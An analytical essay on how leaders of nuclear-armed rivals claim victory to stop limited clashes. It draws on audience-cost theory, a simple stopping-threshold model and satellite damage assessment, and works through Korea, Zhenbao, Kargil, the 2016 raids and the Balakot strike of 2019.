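# Dual victory claims and face-saving exits in limited clashes between nuclear-armed states

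## How a leader can stop fighting without appearing to lose

India and Pakistan fought briefly in the Balakot crisis of February 2019 and again for four days in May 2025. Each time, both governments told their own public that they had won, and both stopped attacking. Such an ending, called a dual victory claim, fits poorly with the usual picture of how fighting ends, in which one side finds that it is losing and gives way.

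Two rival states that both have nuclear weapons form a nuclear dyad. Direct fighting between them counts as a limited clash if both keep it well short of full war, as with a night of air strikes or an exchange of artillery across a border. A stand-down is the decision to stop attacking, with or without a ceasefire. Leaders in a nuclear dyad may want to stand down quite early because every further round carries some risk of nuclear use. But if stopping would look like surrender, they also need a face-saving exit, which is a way to stop fighting without appearing at home to have backed down. A dual victory claim can give both leaders such an exit at once.

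### The price of backing down

The best-known account of why leaders find it hard to stop is Fearon's (1994) game-theoretic model in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, which treats a crisis as a war of attrition. At each moment, each leader chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, the political damage at home from making a threat and not carrying it out. These costs grow as the public confrontation goes on, which makes threats believable, because a leader who would suffer heavily for retreating probably means to stand firm. But the growing costs can also lead to a war that neither leader wanted at the outset, if both commit themselves too deeply before either learns how determined the other is.

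It is doubtful how often leaders in real crises are punished at home for backing down from a threat. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any cases. Leaders mostly kept their threats vague enough to back out of. Publics cared more about whether a policy was sensible than about whether it matched an earlier speech. They also cared about national honour, whether or not the leader had threatened anything. Where these audience costs did appear, the public had usually been hawkish before the leader spoke. A public is plausibly hawkish in the days after an attack on its own country, so the theory may fit limited clashes somewhat better than crises in general. Even so, a leader who made no threat can be punished for visibly losing an air battle, and once shooting has begun, looking beaten probably does a leader more political harm than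 inconsistency.

The theory can be read in two ways when a leader uses limited force. A single air strike could count as at least partly carrying out a threat, which would make it easier for the leader to stop. Snyder and Borghard instead read the theory as implying that force only exposes the leader further if it fails to make the opponent comply. Much must depend on what the leader promised. A leader who promised to punish a neighbour has done so once the missiles land, but the strike alone doesn't fulfil a promise to end the neighbour's support for an armed group.

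Snyder and Borghard, drawing on older historical work, list several excuses open to a leader who wants to retreat. The leader can say that the threat did not cover what the opponent did, that the opponent conceded something else, that a small step already carried out the threat, or that the real response will come later. The public accepts such excuses more readily when the opponent helps, or at least does not jeer. A victory claim goes further by denying that there was a retreat at all. Its success depends on what the public can find out. In one survey experiment that Snyder and Borghard cite, audience costs shrank sharply when the president could shape the public's view of the crisis.

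### Three routes to a dual victory claim

Take two invented states, A and B, with a disputed border between them.

A leader can avoid pressure to retaliate by denying that an attack happened. For example, state A might announce that its commandos crossed the border at night and blew up an ammunition store, while state B says the store caught fire by accident and no foreign soldier entered its territory. A's leader can then claim to have punished B, and B's leader has nothing to avenge, which may be more useful to B's leader than winning an argument about damage. One good piece of evidence, such as a video of the raid or a captured soldier, can make the denial untenable.

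**Disputed damage** can let both leaders claim success. Suppose state A fires missiles at an air base in state B, and both governments acknowledge the strike. A reports destroying eight aircraft in their shelters, while B reports only two holes in a runway, filled by evening. Each public can believe its own government as long as nobody can inspect the shelters. The conflicting accounts tend to become harder to maintain as images, leaks and funerals accumulate.

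Leaders on both sides can claim victory if each points to a different success. For example, state A destroys a fuel depot in state B, and B captures one of A's patrol boats with its crew. A's newspapers print a picture of the burning depot, and B's print one of the boat. More evidence would not embarrass either leader much, because both pictures are genuine and the two claims don't contradict each other. But each side needs a real success, so this doesn't work when only one side is hit.

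### When both leaders can afford to stop

A small calculation, with numbers that serve only as an illustration, makes the condition for stopping exact. Suppose a leader loses 10 units of support if the public sees a defeat, and another round of fighting costs 4. Let p be the chance that the public believes the leader's victory claim. Stopping now carries an expected loss of 10(1 − p), because the claim fails with probability 1 − p. The leader stops if

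10(1 − p) < 4, which means p > 0.6.

This calculation overstates the case for fighting because it assumes that one more round would reliably remove the appearance of defeat, when the next round might go badly too.

Both leaders must pass this test at the same time for the clash to end. Suppose p is 0.7 for each. Each expects to lose 3 by stopping, which is less than the 4 expected from another attack, so both stop. Now suppose photographs of A's burnt-out aircraft circulate, and nothing comparable comes out of B. For A's leader, p drops to 0.4 and the expected loss from stopping rises to 6, so another attack becomes the better choice. B's leader may then be unable to stop even with a p of 0.9, because B will have to respond to A's next strike.

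A leader who wants the fighting to end therefore benefits somewhat when the rival's claim is believed, even if it is false. Publishing proof of A's losses raises B's p and lowers A's. If B's p is already above 0.6, publishing adds little to the leader's credit at home and may lead to another round of fighting. Staying quiet about a rival's false claim is one form of the help from an opponent that Snyder and Borghard describe, but the silence is hard to maintain when journalists have the same photographs.

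Suppose the two leaders' claims contradict each other on a single question, such as whether the missiles hit. If both publics see the same evidence and judge it in the same way, the two values of p add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 0.6. With these numbers, denial and disputed damage therefore work only while the two publics believe different things. This constraint does not apply when the leaders use separate measures of success, because both claims can then be true.

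Let L be the support lost in a visible defeat and C the cost of another round. The leader stops if p, the chance that the victory claim is believed, exceeds 1 − C/L. When L is 10 and C is 4, this threshold is 0.6. Fearon's growing audience costs raise it, to 0.75 if L climbs to 16 while C stays at 4. Fear of nuclear escalation lowers it, to 0.3 if C rises to 7 while L stays at 10. If C passes 10, the leader stops even without a story to tell. Real cases are therefore difficult to interpret, because a stand-down accompanied by two victory claims would look the same whether the claims made it possible to stop or fear alone was enough.

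Nobody observes p directly, so leaders have to guess at it. Historians can't do much better. Snyder and Borghard had fairly systematic opinion data on the United States, Britain and France for the crises they studied, but generally none on India.

### Who knows what, and when

The phrase "uncertainty about the damage" doesn't specify who is uncertain. At least four kinds of observer matter, and they learn things at different speeds.

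- The side that took the hit can send people to walk through the wreckage, so it normally knows most, and first.
- The attacker knows what it launched and may have video from the weapons, but has to judge the result from a distance.
- Each public depends on its own government, on journalists and on whatever commercial satellite firms release.
- Outside governments have satellites and intercepted communications of their own, and often no wish to share them.

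p depends only on what the publics believe. Both governments can know exactly what happened and still have a face-saving exit, as long as their publics don't know. A public can also learn of a loss before its government has decided what to say about it.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 shows how far apart these observers can be, although it was not a clash between nuclear-armed states. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, recounts how CNN published a satellite image of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details of the strike. After a missile killed about 175 people at a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, news outlets used images to show that the United States had probably fired it, which the Pentagon at first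 disputed. By early April, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), many outlets had reported that an American military inquiry had reached the same conclusion. In May the secretary of war was still telling Congress that the matter was under investigation.

Governments once had much firmer control over what the public saw. In 1962 the Kennedy administration relied on its own spy planes to watch Soviet missiles in Cuba, and, according to the political science site Good Authority, its monopoly on the pictures helped it keep the first days of the crisis secret. Private satellite owners now share that control. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) argue in *Private Eyes in the Sky* that these firms give people another source for checking official claims, which affects public support.

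But the firms are not independent of governments. American law lets Washington order companies to withhold images, a power known as shutter control. According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power, and in 2026 it made requests instead. Planet Labs, whose roughly 200 satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day, held back new images of the Gulf for four days from 6 March, extended the delay to fourteen days on 11 March, and began withholding them indefinitely on 4 April. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery, but restrictions were back in the news by November. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that they covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. The stated reason, which Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures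 Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) also reports, was that Iran might use the images to target American troops.

Delaying satellite images matters even if they are eventually released. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checking counts most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the competing accounts are still unsettled. A fourteen-day hold on images would have lasted more than three times as long as the four-day India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025, and both leaders would have decided to stand down before their publics saw any images from orbit. Such a hold would be incomplete, though, because European and Asian firms also sell images, and the government with the most influence over it would not be a party to the fighting.

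### What an analyst can see from orbit

Battle damage assessment means establishing what an attack destroyed. The American military divides it into physical damage, loss of function, and the effect on the larger system the target belongs to. Satellite images mainly show physical damage, and only the part visible from above. An analyst comparing images from before and after a strike can find craters, collapsed roofs and burn marks, and can often tell which building the attacker hit. Deaths are harder to detect this way. Agarkhedkar, in *Balakot and the problem of Battle Damage Assessment*, quotes an American air force officer's remark that "bodies don't cause secondary explosions".

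Damage inside a building is nearly as hard to judge. After the Second World War, American surveyors compared wartime photo analysis with the ruins and found that analysts had struggled to assess bombs that exploded well below the roof. Modern penetrating bombs make this harder because they punch a small hole and explode inside, where the structure contains most of the blast. Agarkhedkar cites a hangar at Syria's T-4 air base, which Israel struck in April 2018. It had lost a few panels on the outside, but photographs of the interior showed almost complete destruction. Agarkhedkar is defending India's account of Balakot, however, and an intact roof is equally consistent with a bomb that did little or missed. A picture of a roof therefore often cannot show whether a bomb destroyed what was inside. Intercepted calls, informants and site visits can, but they take longer, and governments control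 most of them.

How much an analyst can see also depends on resolution, the distance on the ground that one pixel covers. Free images from Sentinel-2, a satellite mission in the European Union's Copernicus programme, have pixels 10 metres wide at best. Maxar's *Clarity and confidence*, a guide from the company now called Vantor, puts most commercial imagery at 2 to 5 metres and the sharpest sensors at 70, 50 and 30 centimetres. Detail grows with the square of the difference, so a single Sentinel-2 pixel covers as much ground as about 1,100 pixels at 30 centimetres. Simple arithmetic gives the consequences for a building of 10 by 15 metres with a round hole in its roof, one metre across:

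| Pixel width | Pixels covering the building | The hole in the roof |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m (Sentinel-2) | 1.5 | under 1% of one pixel |
| 3 m (ordinary commercial) | about 17 | about 9% of one pixel |
| 50 cm (high-resolution commercial) | 600 | about 3 pixels |
| 30 cm (sharpest commercial) | about 1,670 | about 9 pixels |

Free images are still better than these figures suggest when the damage is large. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues, 2026) paired sharp pictures of disaster sites with Sentinel images of the same places and trained a model on the pairs. The model could map building damage fairly well in many disasters. The paper also used Sentinel-1, whose radar works through cloud and darkness. But a precise strike on one shelter is much harder to detect than a flood or an earthquake that wrecks whole streets. The Sentinel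 satellites also return to a place only every few days, so a short clash can begin and end between two passes. Vantor's satellites can revisit a priority site 15 times a day, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*.

Free satellite images work well as a check on sharper images from another source. In May 2026, while American firms were withholding their images, the Washington Post investigated what Iran had hit at American bases. Iranian media had published 128 satellite images of the damage, and *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the reporters compared 109 of them with free Sentinel-2 images. Using this comparison and a search of older Planet images, they counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than Washington had acknowledged. Iran and the American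 military already had evidence of the damage, but the American public did not get this count until more than two months after the war began.

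## Korea, Zhenbao, Kargil and the 2016 raids

Rival governments used face-saving exits like these long before their claims could be checked against private satellite images. American and Soviet airmen fought each other over Korea for more than two years while both governments kept quiet about it. Clashes on the Sino-Soviet border in 1969 and in Kashmir in 1999 and 2016 also ended with convenient official accounts, though these did not always end the danger.

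### Soviet pilots over Korea

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and an American-led United Nations force drove the invaders back almost to the Chinese border. China then entered the war. It needed air cover for the bridges its troops were crossing and had hardly any trained fighter pilots, so Stalin reluctantly sent Soviet units. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991), he had promised Mao that the Soviet Union would handle the air war, then backed away because he feared giving the United States a pretext for a nuclear attack. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb by then, but the Soviets had tested their first only in 1949.

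Stalin compromised by disguising the Soviet pilots. They flew from bases in Manchuria, in jets with North Korean markings, and wore North Korean uniforms. They had orders to speak Korean on the radio. Few if any of them understood it, so they carried a small tablet of common messages spelled out in Cyrillic. They also had to avoid the Yellow Sea and UN-held territory, where the Americans might capture a pilot who bailed out. Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh came down behind UN lines in May 1951 and shot himself.

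American intelligence soon saw through the disguise. At the end of March 1951 the CIA (1951) reported in a secret digest that Air Force listeners had overheard fighter pilots and ground controllers talking "in excellent Russian", with an urgency unlike training. Analysts had suspected Soviet involvement for some time, but they called this the first acceptable evidence. In July 1952 they wrote in a top-secret estimate, *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, that a "de facto air war" existed between the UN and the Soviet Union. According to the veterans' history site Korean War Educator, 72,000 Soviet troops served over the whole war, with a peak of 26,000 in 1952.

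Neither government told its public about the Soviet airmen's role. Soviet officials said only that the dead airmen had been on a "special mission", and buried them in Port Arthur, then a Soviet enclave in Manchuria. Washington also denied the Soviet role, even though an American reporter confirmed it in 1951 and a general admitted it. Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, later explained that if the facts came out, the public "would demand retaliation, and we did not want war with the Soviets". In American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*, the historian Kathryn Weathersby gives the same account of President Truman's motive.

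On 18 November 1952, MiG-15s from Vladivostok attacked three US Navy Panther jets over the Sea of Japan. Four pilots died, according to Liebman's *Panther vs. MiG* (2022), and the US and Soviet governments both denied that the dogfight had happened, even though the MiGs had come straight from Soviet territory. The Navy pilots still received medals for it.

### Carson's theory of tacit collusion

The United States stayed silent about the intercepts, although publishing them would have embarrassed Moscow. The political scientist Austin Carson proposed an explanation in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and developed it in his book *Secret Wars* (2018). He argues that rivals sometimes practise tacit collusion, in which each helps conceal what the other is doing, without any agreement, because both want the war to stay limited.

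The idea draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre, where actors must keep to their parts in front of the audience but can do things backstage that would spoil the play. Carson treats governments as the actors and the public at home as the main audience. Soviet and American pilots could break the limits of the Korean War without the public seeing it, so neither government came under pressure to hit back harder.

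Secrecy also lets the governments send each other a message. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, explains that a leader who intervenes covertly shows enough resolve to fight and enough restraint to avoid an open provocation. This message can still get through if newspapers report the intervention, because the rival can take officials' continued refusal to acknowledge it as a sign that they want to keep the war small. Carson calls such cases open secrets.

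Carson's archival evidence for Korea is strongest on what American officials knew. Winter-Levy reports that in memos from late 1951 and early 1952, intelligence agencies estimated that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved in the war and were flying more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions. Other declassified records show that officials foresaw and then tracked the casualties that covert Soviet and Chinese forces inflicted. Carson also found German files showing that Nazi officials followed the Soviet Union's secret involvement in the Spanish Civil War and adjusted their own to avoid strengthening hawks in Britain and France.

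The files establish that Washington knew and kept silent. They are less clear about why, so Nitze's recollection helps. The 1952 estimate offers some support for the idea that secrecy served as a message. In it, American analysts judged that Moscow almost certainly believed it could add more aircraft over North Korea "under methods presently employed" without serious risk of a wider war. They doubted that Moscow believed it could send Soviet crews over UN-held territory without a grave risk of global war. The analysts therefore thought the Soviets were observing a limit, but they may have inferred it from where the pilots flew rather than from Moscow's secrecy about them. The two are hard to separate because the geographical limit existed partly to protect the secret.

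Older theories hold that governments use secrecy to surprise an enemy or to avoid public opposition to a war. Neither motive explains why a government would keep its enemy's secret. Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020) collects reviews of Carson's book and his reply. In it, the political scientist John Schuessler notes that Carson's theory accounts for 12 of the 16 interventions the book examines.

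Schuessler doubts that the theory would hold when the stakes are high. The major powers in these cases cared enough to intervene, but they could accept losing, and he would not expect the same restraint in an American war with China over Taiwan. Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, points out that a leader who fights in secret can look weak to the public. Truman had some protection because the public could already see the United States fighting on the ground and in the air. Carson accepts that he says too little about this risk in the book. A leader who has just suffered an attack at home, with no open war under way, would be at much greater risk of looking weak.

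### Two private victories

The secrecy also hid a disagreement about who was winning. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps* (1953), the commander of the main Soviet air unit claimed that it had destroyed 1,097 enemy aircraft and lost 319 aircraft and 110 pilots, a ratio of 3.4 aircraft to 1. The US Air Force acknowledged losing 139 aircraft in air combat, and its Sabre pilots claimed 792 MiG-15s. These figures don't cover quite the same aircraft, since the Soviet total includes some allied planes and many of the MiGs had Chinese or North Korean pilots, but the Soviet claim is still nearly eight times the losses the Americans admitted. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the gap to a Soviet habit of accepting pilots' claims without checking them.

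Truman wrote in a memo of April 1954 that "we whipped the Russian air force". A Soviet general with access to the corps report could have written the reverse. Both sides had won according to their own files, but neither government claimed victory publicly, because that would have meant admitting that the two air forces had fought. Soviet veterans began talking in 1989, and the American intelligence documents were released about half a century after the war. Carson notes that standard academic datasets of wars still listed the wrong countries as participants.

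If Carson is right, tacit collusion kept the Korean War from spreading, but the fighting continued until the armistice of July 1953. By the summer of 1952, the talks had narrowed to a single issue, the return of prisoners. Moscow did not need a face-saving way to withdraw its pilots because officially it had none there. It could hand their work to Chinese and North Korean crews without an announcement, although training those crews took longer than Stalin wanted.

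### Zhenbao Island, March 1969

Zhenbao, which Russians call Damansky, is an island in the Ussuri River on the border between China and the Soviet Union. Both countries claimed it, although it had no settlements and no economic value. China had been a nuclear power since 1964. On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers opened fire on a Soviet border patrol there and killed 31 men.

For years historians disagreed about who had started the Zhenbao clash, and Henry Kissinger blamed the Soviets. In 2000 Goldstein interviewed 11 Russian and seven Chinese specialists for *Return to Zhenbao Island* and found broad agreement that China had planned an ambush. Some of the Chinese scholars said that Mao wanted a sizeable clash but no war. The Hoover Institution suggests that Mao wanted a military victory over a major opponent to show the Communist Party congress due in April.

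The Soviet leadership gave its allies an account in which the guards recovered well. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet Report to East German Leadership on Sino-Soviet Border Clashes* (1969) says that more than 200 Chinese soldiers hid on the island overnight in camouflage, and that the Soviet guards then "threw back" the attack and expelled them from Soviet territory. The report mentions dead and wounded on both sides but gives no numbers. Russian accounts from the 1990s, cited by Goldstein, describe something close to paralysis, with units entering the fight piecemeal and taking humiliating losses. Both governments claimed victory for 2 March, according to EBSCO's *Sino-Soviet Tensions Mount Along the Ussuri River Border*, although both forces left the island afterwards.

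A bigger battle followed on 15 March and lasted nine hours, with mortars and artillery. Soviet newspapers then named their dead a few at a time. A press report from that week, Papers Past's *Russian Frontier Toll*, counted at least a dozen names and no official total. Unofficial Soviet sources were already claiming that China had lost far more. The history blog Weapons and Warfare gives the counts that each side eventually published for its own losses, and the figures still don't fit together:

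| Whose figures | Soviet losses | Chinese losses |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet official count, all the fighting | 58 dead, 94 wounded | |
| Chinese official count, all the fighting | | 29 dead, 62 wounded, 1 missing |
| Unofficial Soviet sources, 15 March | about 15 dead | 15 to 20 times the Soviet losses |
| EBSCO, 15 March | about 60 dead and wounded | several hundred dead and wounded |

According to the two official counts, the Soviet Union lost twice as many men as China. A Soviet claim to have won therefore depended on much higher estimates of Chinese losses, which China never accepted. If the unofficial sources were right, China lost between 225 and 300 men on 15 March alone, several times its official figure for all the fighting. Outsiders could not check these figures because the island was remote and both states controlled their press.

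China also captured a Soviet tank. The Soviets had left a damaged T-62, then a new type, on the ice near the Chinese bank. On 17 March they sent 70 soldiers to stop the Chinese from towing it away, but failed. China put the tank on display in Beijing and could cite its capture as a success without relying on casualty figures. The Soviet Union could point to having driven the Chinese off the island. Both governments handed out medals and promotions.

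By the earlier calculation, both governments should have found it easy to stop here, because each had firm control over the news and had told a victory story that few people at home could contradict. Fighting on the scale of mid-March did not recur at Zhenbao, so the stories may have helped the two armies to leave the island alone. But the wider crisis grew worse for another seven months.

American analysts noted a nuclear threat in an unofficial Soviet radio broadcast that March, according to the National Security Archive. In August, another clash in Xinjiang, in China's far west, caused serious casualties, according to The National Interest's *In 1969, Russia and China Nearly Went to Nuclear War*. Some officials in Washington wondered whether Moscow would attack China's nuclear weapons sites. Chinese leaders came to believe the Soviet threats and had left Beijing by October. They also put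 their small nuclear force on full alert, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) describes as the only time China has done so. The nuclear crisis ended when border talks reopened in October, but a settlement took more than another decade.

The victory claims probably failed to end the crisis because they were meant for audiences at home, while the danger by summer came from each government's fear of what the other would do next. Soviet citizens' belief that their guards had won on the Ussuri did not reassure Mao about a surprise nuclear attack. If anything, celebrating a battle makes a rival look more likely to start another.

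### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later, India discovered that armed men from Pakistan had occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. India at first took them for mujahideen, Islamist guerrillas fighting on their own account, but they were paramilitary soldiers under Pakistani army officers. Pakistan never clarified who they were, and according to Defense One's *India’s and Pakistan’s Lies Thwarted a War—For Now*, the Indian government kept calling them militants well after it learned the truth.

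This story was awkward for India because its army was taking heavy losses and needed air strikes to dislodge what the world believed to be a ragtag band. But the truth carried political risks at home. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee had begun a peace process with his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, the year before, and he faced an election within months. If Pakistan's army had seized Indian-held land while the two leaders were talking, Vajpayee would look like a dupe. News of an invasion by regular forces would also have angered Indians far more than news of another infiltration, and they might have wanted the war carried into Pakistan.

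Pakistan's government had a simpler interest in the story, because it could deny losing a battle across the Line of Control if its army had never officially crossed it. The United States and others pressed for a withdrawal but were content to let Sharif keep up the pretence, since the alternative was to make him publicly disown his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who had planned the operation. In July Sharif travelled to Washington and agreed to restore the Line of Control. He could present this as using his influence over guerrillas to secure peace, though he was in fact withdrawing his own troops from positions that India was retaking with heavy casualties.

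By then both governments and Washington knew who had been on the mountains, so the story was for the two publics, much as one would expect from Carson's theory. Kargil also weakens Schuessler's objection a little, since both India and Pakistan regard Kashmir as too important to lose. The collusion was far from complete, though, and Kargil was closer to an open secret than to the hidden air war over Korea. In June India released recordings of telephone calls in which Musharraf discussed the operation with another general, so an attentive newspaper reader in Delhi could have worked out the Pakistani army's role before the fighting stopped.

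The Defense One account is also an interpretation, written 20 years later, and it infers Indian motives from Indian politics. India was retaking the ground and the United States was putting heavy pressure on Pakistan, so Sharif might have had to withdraw with or without a cover story. The story does at least seem to have made the withdrawal less humiliating and so somewhat easier to order.

India recovered the posts and could celebrate a real victory. Pakistan's story let it avoid admitting defeat but gave it little to celebrate. It also left the quarrel between Sharif and the army unresolved. Musharraf overthrew Sharif that October, partly because of Kargil. A story that saves a leader's face in public may do little for him among generals who know what happened.

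### The raids of September 2016

Early on 18 September 2016 gunmen attacked an Indian army camp at Uri in Kashmir and killed 19 soldiers. Prime Minister Narendra Modi blamed Pakistan. He had faced criticism for doing nothing after a January attack on the Pathankot air base. On 29 September the Indian army's director general of military operations announced that troops had "conducted surgical strikes" on terrorist launch pads across the Line of Control.

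In the same announcement, quoted by the Stimson Center, he said that the operations "have since ceased" and that India had no plans to continue them. He also asked Pakistan's army to cooperate against terrorism. India had not told the United States about the operations beforehand. Afterwards it assured Washington that it did not want escalation, and American officials passed the message on to Islamabad.

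Pakistan denied that any such raid had taken place and took a group of ambassadors and high commissioners from Islamabad to the supposed location to see for themselves. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, argue that this denial kept the episode from becoming a crisis. If the Pakistani public had accepted that Indian soldiers had crossed in force, it might have demanded revenge. Instead, the government had nothing to avenge and could portray India as boastful. Meanwhile, Modi could tell Indians that he had punished Pakistan.

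The facts of the raids are still disputed. Pakistan's army could inspect the places India named and presumably knows what happened. Yusuf, who later served as Pakistan's national security adviser, reports a widespread view that the raids, if they occurred, were no different from the small incursions both armies routinely make, and that only India's announcement was new. Indian officers would probably disagree. The dispute hardly matters for the face-saving exit, because Pakistan's denial left Modi's claim intact among Indians and gave Pakistanis no defeat to react to, whether Pakistan was concealing a real attack or correcting an exaggerated one.

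Pakistan had other reasons to hold back besides its denial. India had said its operation was over, Washington had confirmed this in private, and any damage must have been small. Any one of these might have been enough without the denial. Soldiers raiding on foot at night also leave very little for a satellite to photograph, so both accounts were unusually hard to disprove.

Yusuf and Zeb see longer-term drawbacks. Pakistan's failure to retaliate may have persuaded Indian leaders that they could use limited force and rely on Washington to restrain the other side. The American response, which hinted that India had been within its rights, may have encouraged the same belief. Modi's government had also advertised the raids as a success, so after the next attack it would face questions about why they had failed to deter it. This is a commitment trap, in which a past victory claim obliges a leader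 to do at least as much in the next crisis. India's strikes did grow in scale in 2019 and again in 2025.

### The routes compared

Governments relied mainly on denial in three of the four cases, but they denied different things. The air war over Korea and the ground war at Kargil were public knowledge, so the official denials concerned who was fighting. In 2016, Pakistan denied that the attack had happened, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done with the single dogfight of November 1952.

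| Clash | Route to an exit | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–1953 | Both governments denied that Soviet pilots were fighting Americans | Helped to limit the war but did not end it |
| Zhenbao, 1969 | Disputed damage, plus separate successes: a captured tank and a cleared island | Left each side's fear of the other untouched, and the crisis worsened until October |
| Kargil, 1999 | Both governments treated soldiers as militants | Spared Pakistan an admission of defeat but gave it no victory, and did not protect Sharif from his army |
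| September 2016 | Pakistan denied the event | May have encouraged India to strike again, and tied Modi to his own claim |

None of these clashes grew into a major war between the two nuclear powers, so they cannot show how often face-saving accounts fail to prevent one. Their locations also made such accounts easier to maintain. Independent observers could not easily reach the skies over the Yalu, a frozen border river, a Himalayan ridge or the Pakistani side of the Line of Control, and the governments involved controlled access. Governments have much less control over who can reach the site of an air strike on a building with a known address.

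## Balakot, February 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in a convoy near Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, an Islamist armed group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. India had to hold a general election by May, and Modi had told voters since 2016 that he answered such attacks with force. Bisaria, then India's envoy to Pakistan and home for consultations, recalls in *Pulwama* that India's army chief told him the reprisal would be much bigger than the 2016 raids. Pakistan's military had also made restraint harder for itself. Its spokesman, Major General Asif Ghafoor, said on 22 February that Pakistan would "dominate the escalation ladder" in any fight.

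Early on 26 February, Indian jets bombed a site near Balakot, a town in Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province. The site was outside disputed Kashmir, and India had not bombed Pakistani soil since the 1971 war. On 27 February, Pakistani jets attacked across the Line of Control in daylight. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman. Prime Minister Imran Khan announced on 28 February that Pakistan would release Varthaman, who returned to India on 1 March. Artillery fire continued along the Line of Control, but neither air force struck again.

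### Two accounts of one air strike

Pakistan's military announced the strike hours before India said anything. It had denied the 2016 raids altogether, but Bisaria considers the air strike "not deniable", and the explosions had woken the villages around the site. Ghafoor disputed the damage instead. He said Pakistani fighters had challenged the intruders, who dropped their bombs on empty ground as they fled, and he posted photographs of craters and splintered trees.

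At 11.30 that morning India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, read out a short text and took no questions. According to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Statement by Foreign Secretary on 26 February 2019* (2019), India had struck the biggest Jaish-e-Mohammed training camp and killed "a very large number" of terrorists, trainers and senior commanders. The ministry gave no figure, but a senior official privately told reporters that about 300 militants had died, and Indian newspapers and television channels spread the number. On 3 March Amit Shah, president of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party, put it at more than 250, according to *Satellite images show madrasa buildings still standing at scene of Indian bombing* (2019), a Reuters report carried by Arab News. Air Vice Marshal R.G.K. Kapoor had told a press conference on 28 February that a casualty figure would be "premature", according to a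 review of the evidence in The Wire, but added, "We got the desired effect."

This arrangement suited the government. Voters heard a striking number, but nobody could hold a ministry to it because no ministry had issued it. Asking for proof was also politically risky. When Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal, asked how many people had died and where the bombs had fallen, Modi accused critics like her of helping India's enemies.

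### What analysts found in the satellite images

DFRLab, which investigates public images and videos for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* (2019) on 28 February, two days after the strike. The lab located the site by matching buildings and clumps of trees in local footage to satellite pictures. It then compared Planet satellite images from 25 and 27 February and found impacts in woodland about 100 metres from the nearest structures, but no visible damage to the buildings. It said trees or low image resolution could hide some damage, but thought this highly improbable.

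On 1 March Nathan Ruser of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writing in The Wire, reported similar results from a Planet image of 27 February. He looked for places where healthy vegetation had disappeared and identified three impact areas, 150 to 200 metres from the edge of the facility. His distances are longer than DFRLab's, perhaps because the two measured between different points.

Reuters then obtained a much sharper Planet image, taken on 4 March. It showed at least six buildings at the madrasa, or religious school, run by Jaish-e-Mohammed, and looked almost unchanged from an image taken in April 2018. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist in satellite images of weapons sites, examined it and three others taken within hours, and saw no evidence of bomb damage. Williams, in *Beyond Posturing and Rhetoric*, compared a picture from 6 March with images from 2017 and also found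 none. A month after the strike, Ruser returned to the subject in The Strategist's *India’s strike on Balakot*, using a sharper picture from another supplier.

| Analysis | Image | Finding | Distance of craters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab, 28 February | Planet, 25 and 27 February | Impacts in woodland, buildings intact | About 100 m from nearest structures |
| Ruser in The Wire, 1 March | Planet, 27 February, 3 m pixels | Three impact areas, no damage to the facility | 150 to 200 m from edge of facility |
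| Reuters in Arab News, 6 March | Planet, 4 March, 72 cm detail | Six or more buildings standing, no holes or scorching | Not measured |
| Williams, March | 6 March, compared with 2017 | No damage | Not measured |
| The Strategist, 27 March | European Space Imaging, 27 February | Roofs conspicuously undamaged | Similar misses, all in nearly the same direction |

The distances are puzzling because of the weapon. Unnamed Indian defence officials said that the jets had used the SPICE 2000, an Israeli kit that turns a 2,000-pound bomb into a guided glide bomb. Its circular error probable is 3 metres, meaning that half the bombs should land within 3 metres of the programmed point. If the errors follow a bell curve in each direction, the chance of missing by more than r metres is

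P(miss > r) = 2^(−(r/3)²).

Ordinary scatter would make about one bomb in 2,200 miss by more than 10 metres, and practically none miss by more than 100. Several bombs missed by about 100 metres or more, so either somebody programmed the wrong coordinates or somebody meant the bombs to miss.

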